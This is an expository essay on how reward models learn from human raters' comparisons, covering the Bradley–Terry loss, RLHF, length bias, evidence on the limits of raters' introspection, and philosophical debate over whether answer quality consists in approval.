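# Predicting rater approval and modeling the grounds of approval in reward models

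## How a reward model learns from raters' choices

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. It takes a prompt (a question or an instruction) and an answer, and usually outputs one number, called the score. A higher score means that raters are more likely to choose that answer over another. Training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take far more judgments than people could supply, so developers collect a limited number from people, train a reward model on them, and use its scores for the rest.

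Rater approval is a human rater's judgment of an answer, usually given by choosing it over another. The grounds of approval are the features of the answer that explain why raters approve of it, such as being correct or sounding confident. Developers normally train a reward model on approval alone, and the model may or may not learn to represent the grounds as well. This matters in practice because developers then use the model to score answers that no rater has seen.

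### Rating by comparison

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and indicated which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The team asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula.

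*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended it to requests of all kinds. For that paper, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

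In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert gives a simple example of a rated pair. The prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks A, and the training data then contain the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice.

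Most pairs are less clear-cut. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and in the summarization project the researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) attributes such disagreement to the lack of an unambiguous right answer, especially when two outputs are similar, so even raters who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent disagree. A reward model therefore has to predict how likely a rater is to choose each output, because a single verdict on each pair would be wrong about many raters.

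### From choices to scores

The standard way to get from scores to probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each item has a strength $p$, a positive number, and the chance that item A beats item B is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. An item of strength 2 beats an item of strength 1 two times in three. Neural networks more naturally output numbers that can also be negative, so developers write the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. The formula then becomes

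$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

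Suppose a reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 1.2 and the vague answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will choose the Rayleigh answer over the vague one.

To build such a model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. At first the scores are arbitrary. Training then goes through the rated pairs, scores both answers in each pair with the same network, and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the rater's choice. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

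$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen answer preferred to rejected answer}).$$

If the rater chose A, the loss in the example is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17. Training changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the predicted probability of the answer the rater rejected, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B. A choice of A increases the difference between the two scores, and a choice of B reduces it. When raters are divided, these effects balance where the predicted chance of A equals the share of raters who choose A. If 73 raters in 100 prefer the Rayleigh answer, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.0.

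The loss depends only on the two scores and on which answer won. One rater may choose the Rayleigh answer because it is correct, another because it sounds like an expert wrote it, and a third by pressing the wrong key, but all three leave the same record, which produces the same change in the parameters. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, since people go on making mistakes even when one option is far better. This assumption accounts for how often raters make mistakes but adds no information about why they choose the answers they do.

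The formula also simplifies the raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions:

- preferences are transitive, so that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- one number per answer determines them;
- only the difference between the two numbers affects the probability;
- it makes no difference which rater is judging.

Real raters often violate these assumptions. If half of them want brevity and the other half want completeness, a single score can at best fit the mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complicated process, not as a claim that human values are one number. A reward model's single output is a modeling choice and is not evidence that raters have one quantity in mind.

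### Why only differences on the same prompt matter

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8 and the predicted chance is still 0.69. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore identify the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

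A score of 3 on a poem and a score of 1 on a piece of tax advice therefore do not show that the poem is the better answer, or that raters would like it more. Zero has no special meaning either. The InstructGPT team simply shifted the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws the practical conclusion that one should test a reward model on how well it predicts choices it was not trained on, on whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and on what happens when developers put it to use. Reading the raw score as an amount of goodness is a mistake. (Passing the first of those tests does not settle what the score rests on, because models that rely on different features can fit the same choices.)

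### Reward models that write out reasons

*CAMEL* (2026) contrasts scalar reward models with generative ones, the main alternative. A scalar model takes one answer at a time and outputs only a score. A generative model takes the prompt and both answers, writes an assessment of them, and then gives a verdict, A or B. The probability that the model assigns to the letter A serves as the predicted chance that raters prefer A. Scalar models are fast and stable, but a score alone offers little to interpret. Generative models produce text that a person can read, but running them takes more computation as that text gets longer.

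The simplest generative reward model is a general-purpose language model that a developer instructs, without special training, to compare two answers, explain its choice and finish with a letter naming the better one. Developers can also train one by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training strengthens those that receive a high reward. In the usual setup, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the model receives 1 if its verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 if it does not. The written reasons are not rewarded. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that such a model can pick a winner from superficial cues like length and then write an assessment to match. The scalar model starts out with the same weakness because it also learns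 from verdicts, but the generative model states reasons that someone can check.

Written reasons don't guarantee better predictions either. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that generative models that critique before scoring did not consistently beat scalar ones on standard tests. Models trained for more structured reasoning did, but only above about 14 billion parameters.

The two designs can also work together. The language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained with a generative reward model that compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new one wins. The developers converted that confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate and used it as the reward.

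### What developers do with the score

The simpler use is best-of-n selection. A language model produces $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. If developers then train the language model on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Lambert notes that picking the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, rather than the best answer to each, can bias the selection toward easy prompts.

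The more far-reaching use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which the score becomes the reward for training the language model. Developers begin with a language model that they have already trained to imitate good answers. It produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

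$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.23 points. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the language model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are more likely to be right.

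If this training ran perfectly, the resulting model would give each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either of the two answers about the sky, which scored 1.2 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model would give the Rayleigh answer about five times as often as the vague one. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would do so about 3,000 times as often. A constant added to both scores still cancels out, but the size of the gap between them now matters, whereas best-of-n selection uses only their order. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different language models, as Lamparth and colleagues observe.

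RLHF works by the standard of rater approval. Raters preferred summaries from a model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with RLHF to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, was preferred to the references 43% of the time. Raters also preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. But these results measure success with the same kind of judgment used in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted their judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what anyone really cares about.

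### What prediction requires

Christiano and colleagues describe the score as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". In statistics, a latent factor is an unobserved quantity that makes the observed data probable if we assume it. Saying that the Rayleigh answer had the higher score explains little about why raters chose it, because developers fitted the score to choices of that kind.

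Still, the network has to compute the score from something in the text. In the sky example, the better answer gives the actual mechanism, but it also uses technical vocabulary, sounds confident and is slightly longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length alone can account for much of what some reward models score highly. A score based on any of these features would predict the rater's choice on this pair, and the loss would be the same. What must a model contain to predict approval, and is that the same as containing the grounds of approval?

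## Three meanings of "why raters approve"

Whether a model that predicts approval also contains the grounds of approval depends on what counts as a ground. "Why did the raters choose that answer?" can mean what led them to choose it, what they had in mind, or what was good about the answer, and these can differ.

In an invented example, a user asks why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow although it gets water every day. Answer A, which is two sentences long, says the cause is probably too much water and advises letting the soil dry out. Answer B, which runs to five paragraphs under neat headings, states confidently that the plant lacks iron and recommends a fertilizer. The cause is actually too much water, so A is right and B is wrong. Six in ten raters choose B and explain that it is thorough and clear.

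A cause of approval is a feature whose change would change how often raters approve, whether or not they notice it. Suppose someone cuts B down to two hedged sentences with the same wrong diagnosis, and only half the raters now choose it over A. Suppose also that correcting the diagnosis in the long version, and leaving everything else alone, makes no difference: six in ten still choose it. Then length, layout and tone are between them causes of approval, and the diagnosis is not. (It would take separate edits to find out how much each of the three contributes.)

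A rater's reason is something the rater thinks counts in favor of the answer. In this example, the reason is that B is thorough and clear. Some datasets record such reasons, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences in which raters wrote a justification for each choice. A keyword search linked 49.4% of the justifications to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to verbosity, so real raters sometimes mention length.

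A good-making feature makes an answer better, whatever raters think of it. In the example, this feature is the correct diagnosis, which A has and B lacks. This sense assumes that an answer can be better even if raters don't think so, which is open to dispute.

Philosophers of action make a similar distinction between the last two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favor an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The two are often the same. A rater who grows houseplants might choose A because its diagnosis is right, and the diagnosis would then be a cause, a reason and a good-making feature. The three differ when raters can't check what matters or don't notice what is influencing them.

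The word "causal" also has another meaning in work on reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) calls factuality and relevance "causal attributes" because they determine an answer's quality. It calls length and formatting "spurious attributes" because they correlate with preference without determining quality. In the plant example, B's length would be spurious in this sense even though it wins votes. The paper's causal attributes make an answer good, but they need not cause raters to approve of it.

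Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the link between causal attributes and true quality would hold with different raters, whereas correlations with spurious attributes might not. Comparing groups of raters might then help distinguish the two kinds of attribute, but only if the groups differ in how much they like long answers.

### Why a model of the causes keeps the bias

Suppose a reward model represents the causes of approval perfectly. Length is one of those causes, so the model has to represent it, and it would predict the raters' choices less well if it ignored length. To match a six-in-ten preference for B over A, the model must score B higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

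Optimizing for the score then makes the preference more extreme. Best-of-n selection between these two answers returns B every time, although four in ten raters preferred A. If a language model starts equally likely to give either answer, ideal reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it give B about 58 times as often as A. The user gets the wrong diagnosis even though the reward model predicted the raters correctly.

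Knowing the causes does help a developer correct the bias, because the developer can subtract the amount that length contributes. But the developer first has to decide to remove the effect of length and keep that of clarity. That decision depends on a view about what makes an answer good, which the record of which answers won doesn't contain. Length is also sometimes a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. A user who asks for every common cause of yellow leaves needs a longer answer than this one did.

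Modeling the raters' reasons wouldn't correct the error in this example either. Their reason, "thorough and clear", also favors B, so a model that rewarded whatever raters describe in those words would still pick the wrong diagnosis. Reasons help more when they refer to something raters have checked.

### How well people can report what moves them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot reliably say what influenced their judgments, so asking raters why they approve of a response may not reveal the causes. In one experiment, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and virtually everyone denied that position had played a part when asked directly. In another study,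 378 people judging four different nightgowns also tended to choose the rightmost one.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles rating answers. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, yet most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that the features had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them judge the features more harshly. A rater could make the same mistake with B if they like its assured tone, come to believe it is accurate for that reason, and then cite accuracy as the ground for their choice.

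People also reported influences that weren't there. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's reported emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by relying on a theory of what would plausibly cause them. Their explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. On this account, a rater will more readily cite thoroughness than length, because thoroughness sounds like a proper reason to trust a diagnosis.

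The main criticism of the stockings experiment is that position was the wrong thing to ask about. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up Smith and Miller's 1978 argument that shoppers look at the items from left to right and may prefer the current item if it is no worse than the one before. When the stockings are identical, this rule selects the rightmost pair. On this account, position affects only the order of inspection and the choice depends on a judgment of quality, so people who cite quality are reporting their decision correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection.

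The criticism also applies to the plant example. Perhaps the raters did decide by thoroughness, and B seemed thorough because it was long. In that case they reported their reason correctly, but a developer who reads "thorough" still doesn't learn that padding would have had the same effect. The developer needs to know this to predict how the reward model will treat other long answers.

A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review adds that identical stockings leave people with no good reason to report, which encourages them to make one up. The experiment may therefore reveal little about choices for which people do have reasons. This objection is fair for most pairs of answers, which differ in ways worth citing, but it is weaker for pairs so close that raters are nearly guessing. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong,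 and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested the link between choices and reasons more directly. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was no more than 26% even with every sign of detection counted, including those in later interviews.

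People's explanations for swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face they were holding was solemn, so the explanations sometimes included at least part of the real reason. The team named the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) also found it with jam and tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

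*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the test with 50 people who compared chatbot answers. Each person judged 20 pairs, and for four of them, the page where they justified their choice showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

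But people can notice a swap without objecting to it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and gave them five seconds to look at the result before explaining the choice. Participants reported 56% of the 328 swaps. After the experimenters revealed the trick and handed out a sheet with all the pairs, participants correctly identified 84% of the swaps. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they had not reported, as pupils do in surprise. Of the ten people who reported no swaps during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it, and eight said they had just given reasons for the photograph in front of them.

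This weakens choice blindness as evidence that people don't know their own preferences, but it does less to restore confidence in written justifications. Many of the writers made a convincing case for something they had not chosen, whether or not they had noticed the swap. A fluent and specific justification is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of the rater's actual reason.

Better evidence for introspection comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a movie's plot. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these ratings with the real weights, estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies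 of homes and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accurate guesses, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. The participants evidently had some information about their own choices that an outsider lacked.

They also had favorable conditions. The researchers listed the relevant attributes and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Raters of AI answers often have no such list, and a list may leave out something important. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings was length, which the survey of their priorities had not covered. So a rater's report that an answer gave the wrong diagnosis is better evidence of what influenced that rater than the lack of a remark about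 the answer's length.

### What it means for a model to represent a feature

"Represent" is also ambiguous. In one sense, a reward model represents a feature if its score depends on that feature. If replacing the wrong diagnosis with the right one raises the score while everything else stays the same, the model represents correctness, at least for this answer. The test compares a matched pair, two answers that ideally differ in only one feature. Real pairs only approximate this. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, have a language model rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one attribute, but the rewriting may alter others.

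A model can also represent a feature in the sense that it can state it, which only a generative reward model can do directly. This can be tested by comparing the model's reasons with those of human raters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a measure called rationale consistency, the share of the human reasons that the model's own reasons recover. In one of its examples, two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, both picked the advertisement that the human expert preferred, but o3-mini gave none of the expert's four reasons, while o3 gave three. Even when a model's stated reasons match the human ones, they may not have produced its verdict, and the same is true of people's stated reasons.

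Finally, a feature may be readable from the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to a score. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the feature from those numbers. If a probe can distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones in answers it was not trained on, the information is present in the network, but the score may not depend on it. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it may well contain facts about overwatering that its final layer doesn't use. To find out whether the score depends on the information, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see whether the score changes.

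Three methods could therefore give different results for the same reward model on the plant question. A probe might find the right diagnosis in the model's internal activity, its written assessment might give thoroughness as the reason for preferring B, and a matched pair might show that its score depends on length.

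## Deciding whether quality explains approval or consists in it

In the houseplant example, answer A was better than answer B although six in ten raters chose B. That description assumes that an answer's quality is different from raters' approval. Someone could object that "better" only means that people would prefer the answer in the right circumstances. Quality could then hardly explain approval, because it would consist in approval. Philosophers have debated the same question about piety, color, humor and moral value.

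### Plato's question about piety

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that the pious is what all the gods love. *Applications in the Philosophy of Religion* (2013), a course handout, infers from this answer that, necessarily, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates accepts this equivalence and asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

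The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* restates the two positions in modern terms. Socrates holds that piety lies in the nature of the act and that the gods respond to it, while Euthyphro holds that the gods' love makes the act pious. Both positions predict the same list of pious acts, so a complete record of what the gods love would not settle the matter. Likewise, even if a panel of raters approved of every good answer and no bad ones, their ratings would fit both the view that they detect quality and the view that their approval constitutes it.

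### Response-dependent properties

A response-dependent property is one that a thing has in virtue of the responses it tends to produce in certain subjects under certain conditions. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Whether a joke is humorous, for instance, may depend on whether people would laugh at it in certain circumstances. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, gives this example along with the fashionable and the nauseating. Applied to goodness, the idea takes the form of a biconditional, a statement that two things always go together:

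$$x \text{ is good} \iff \text{subjects } S \text{ would respond to } x \text{ with } R \text{ under conditions } C.$$

A theory of this kind must specify the subjects, the response and the relevant conditions. For red, the subjects might be people with normal eyesight, the response that the thing looks red to them, and the conditions might include daylight. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories of value on which the response is a favorable attitude.

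Not every favorable attitude counts as valuing something. *The Case against Evaluative Realism* (López de Sa, 2006) defends a version of David Lewis's theory, on which to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires the cigarette without valuing it. In the same way, a rater may enjoy an answer that flatters them and wish they didn't. Choosing that answer would be the kind of approval a reward model learns from, but it would not show that the rater values the answer in Lewis's sense.

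The biconditional also concerns what people would do, which can differ from what they did. A tired audience may not laugh at a funny joke, and an answer nobody has read may be one people would approve of. Someone who holds that quality consists in approval therefore need not accept that B is the better answer about the houseplant. They can say that A is better because raters who knew about overwatering and had time to think would choose it. They disagree with the opposing view about what makes A better, and a majority vote for B refutes neither view.

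Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, contrasts defining good things as those people are disposed to approve of with defining them as those people are disposed to judge good. Only the first definition explains goodness in other terms, because the second uses the word "good" to define itself. The wording of a rating task makes the same difference. Raters can answer "Which do you prefer?" by reporting a liking, but to answer "Which is better?" they already need some idea of what would make an answer better. Johnston made the related objection, quoted in the lecture notes, that a belief must have a content before it can settle which things it is true of.

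### Wright's order-of-determination test

A biconditional of this form can be true even when the property has nothing to do with us. A square tile looks square to normal observers in normal conditions, and what looks square to them is generally square, but nobody thinks that our looking makes the tile square. The philosopher Crispin Wright therefore asks whether people's best judgments, the ones they make in good conditions, merely reflect which things have a property or determine which things have it. He calls this the order of determination. Realists believe that the truth about the world does not depend on what people actually believe, a belief Wright describes as "modest" in his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*.

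Wright's test is whether anyone who has the concept could know the biconditional a priori, that is, by reflection alone. If we could learn it only from experience, we could imagine it being false. For example, we could imagine a thing having the property even though people's best judgment was that it didn't. In that case, something other than judgment would determine who is right.

Red seems to pass, because anyone who has the concept knows that red things look red to people with normal sight in good light. Square fails because we can also find out whether something is square by measuring whether it has four equal sides and four right angles, and we trust the measurement over how the thing looks. We know only from experience that tiles which look square in good light also measure as square.

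Someone could make the biconditional for "square" knowable a priori by building accurate judgment into its conditions. In Yates's example, a thing is square if and only if it is disposed to look square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, in conditions conducive to doing so. This is true by definition, so it tells us nothing about squareness. Wright rules out such "whatever it takes" clauses by requiring a substantial specification of the subjects and conditions. For color, he asks for an attentive observer with normal eyesight, an object in full view, and the kind of light found outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. With similar details for "square", the biconditional may still be true, but we can no longer know that by reflection alone.

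The conditions also must not presuppose facts about the property. To judge the shape of a solid object, an observer has to walk around it, and the object must keep its shape in the meantime. Requiring the shape to stay constant assumes that the object already has one, whatever the observer concludes. Wright considers avoiding this assumption by having several people look from different sides at the same moment, but the problem about measurement remains.

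Finally, the claim that judgment determines the property must explain the match between the two at least as well as any other explanation does. Pain shows why Wright needs this requirement. Anyone who understands the concept of pain can know by reflection that people are in pain exactly when they judge that they are. But the match holds because people feel their pain directly, and their judging doesn't create it.

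There is one technical complication. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room, and when someone turns on the light to judge its color, it turns green. The biconditional then wrongly implies that it was not red in the dark, because it would not have looked red in good light. Wright's solution is to put the conditions first:

$$\text{if } C \text{ holds, then } (x \text{ is red} \iff S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is red}).$$

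The formula now covers only cases in which the light is already on. This problem rarely arises in rating text because reading an answer does not change it.

### What the test implies for answers

Quality has several components, and Wright's test gives different results for them. The correctness of a diagnosis is like squareness. Someone can unpot the houseplant and check for waterlogged soil and rotting roots, and what they find overrides any number of raters' votes. Whether an answer is amusing is more like redness, since it is hard to see what could show that a joke is funny if nobody would ever be amused by it. Clarity also depends on readers, but on whether they would understand the answer, which differs from approval because readers can approve of an answer they have misunderstood.

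The overall verdict is harder because it involves weighing these components against each other. Wright found a similar difficulty in moral judgment. His example is judging whether a remark was culpably insensitive. To do this well, a person has to examine the speaker's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no errors of fact or logic, and pay full attention. They must also be morally suitable, which means roughly having the right principles or sentiments. But this last condition can't be stated without assuming moral facts, and it comes close to guaranteeing a correct judgment. Wright concludes that moral value doesn't resemble color in the relevant respect. He does not think it resembles shape either, because shape interacts with an object's other qualities, and with perceivers, in many ways that moral value does not.

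The same difficulty arises for "good answer". Suppose the biconditional refers to raters who have read both answers in full, spent ten minutes on them and learned from an expert what is wrong with the plant. A rater could meet all of these substantial conditions and still choose B for its neat headings. We could exclude that rater by requiring raters to give accuracy its proper weight, but "proper weight" presupposes a view about what makes an answer good. The biconditional may be false without this requirement, but adding it means that raters' approval no longer determines quality by itself.

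This doesn't prove that quality is independent of people. Someone could reply that a rater who knows the diagnosis is wrong and still prefers B has a different taste in answers, and that B is better for this rater. That reply is more plausible if the rater wants something pleasant to read than if they want to save the plant.

### Johnston's missing explanation argument

Johnston's argument concerns explanation. It aims to show that if "red" just meant "disposed to look red", we would lose an explanation that we ordinarily rely on, namely that things look red because they are red. In Yates's reconstruction, it has three premises:

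1. **The equivalence.** It is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. ("Necessary" means that it could not have been otherwise.)
2. **The ordinary explanation.** Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red.
3. **The substitution principle.** Suppose two statements are equivalent, and this is both a priori and necessary. If one of them correctly explains some fact about the world, then putting the other in its place does not produce an explanation that we can know to be false by reflection alone.

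The equivalence lets us replace "they are red" in the ordinary explanation with "they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions". The explanation then becomes "some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions". Nothing explains itself, so we can know that this explanation fails without examining any red things. Johnston calls such a sentence an "explanatory solecism". The three premises therefore can't all be true.

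Johnston rejects the equivalence. He keeps the ordinary explanation because we perceive colors, and he thinks we can perceive a quality only if it helps explain how things appear to us. On his view, a tomato's redness has to be what gives it the disposition to look red.

The substitution principle is plausible in simple cases. If the soil is soggy because someone waters it every day, it is also true that the soil is soggy because there is no day on which nobody waters it. The new sentence is clumsy but still explains the soggy soil. The lecture notes attribute to Johnston a stronger principle, that the new explanation must be true. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the new explanation won't be obviously empty.

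Piety is a simpler example. If being pious just is being loved by the gods, and the gods love pious acts because they are pious, then the gods love those acts because the gods love them. *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) describes how Johnston's argument applies to Euthyphro's view and to several modern theories, including John McDowell's comparison of value with perceptible qualities.

The version for answers has the same structure. Suppose it is a priori and necessary that an answer is good if and only if it is disposed to win raters' approval in suitable conditions. Suppose also that answer A is disposed to win their approval in those conditions because it is good. Substitution then gives the claim that A is disposed to win raters' approval in suitable conditions because it is disposed to do so.

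Anyone who accepts the substitution principle has to give something up. They can deny that "good answer" means "answer that suitable raters would approve of", or they can stop citing an answer's goodness to explain why suitable raters are disposed to approve of it. What they can't do is define quality by approval and then offer quality as the reason why approval goes where it does. (Some philosophers deny that the explanation goes missing, among them Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, who blames a flawed formulation of response-dependence.)

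### A conclusion about concepts

Even if every step is sound, the argument only shows something about our concepts. If the equivalence is not both a priori and necessary, then "red" does not mean "disposed to look red". But different concepts can pick out the same property. People used the word "water" for centuries before learning that water is H₂O, which they could not have found out by reflection. As Yates points out, redness might likewise turn out to be the disposition to look red. The equivalence would then be necessary but not knowable a priori, so the substitution principle would not apply, because it only covers statements whose equivalence we can know a priori.

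Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005) separates concepts from properties in a different way. On the account he prefers, "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light. The word came to refer to that property through people's responses, because they learned the word by relying on how things look.

An answer's goodness could still be a disposition to win approval, even if "good" doesn't mean that. But a developer who relied on this possibility would need evidence that quality and the approval of a suitable panel go together, because the meaning of the words wouldn't guarantee it. It is unclear what that evidence would be. Chemists could identify samples of water before they knew its composition, but to collect samples of good answers in the same way, someone would have to recognize them without relying on the panel.

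### Whether value needs the missing explanation

The argument about color depends on the ordinary explanation being true, and López de Sa doubts that its counterpart is true for value. Certain things may amuse us because they lead us to expect a connection between ideas that we know are unconnected. López de Sa argues that an explanation of our amusement would cite features like this one, and that we would not add, as a further cause, that the things are funny. So if funniness is response-dependent, Johnston's argument removes an explanation we never relied on. López de Sa extends this to value in general, arguing that some complicated causal story presumably explains why we value what we do, but that "because it is good" is not part of it.

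When people say they laughed because a joke was funny, they are usually explaining a particular laugh and ruling out other explanations, such as politeness or nerves. López de Sa asks instead why people have the general disposition to find such jokes amusing, and "because they are funny" is a poor answer. The lecture notes treat nausea in the same way. Saying that something nauseates people because it is nauseating doesn't give a real cause, so Johnston's argument does not threaten a response-dependent account of the nauseating.

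Explanations of ratings follow a similar pattern. "She chose it because it was better" is informative if she might instead have pressed the wrong key, but much less so if the question is why well-informed raters tend to approve of answers like A. A useful reply would mention that A identifies the overwatering, gives a remedy and takes ten seconds to read. Someone who defines quality by approval can give this reply in full, so they lose only the summary "because it is good".

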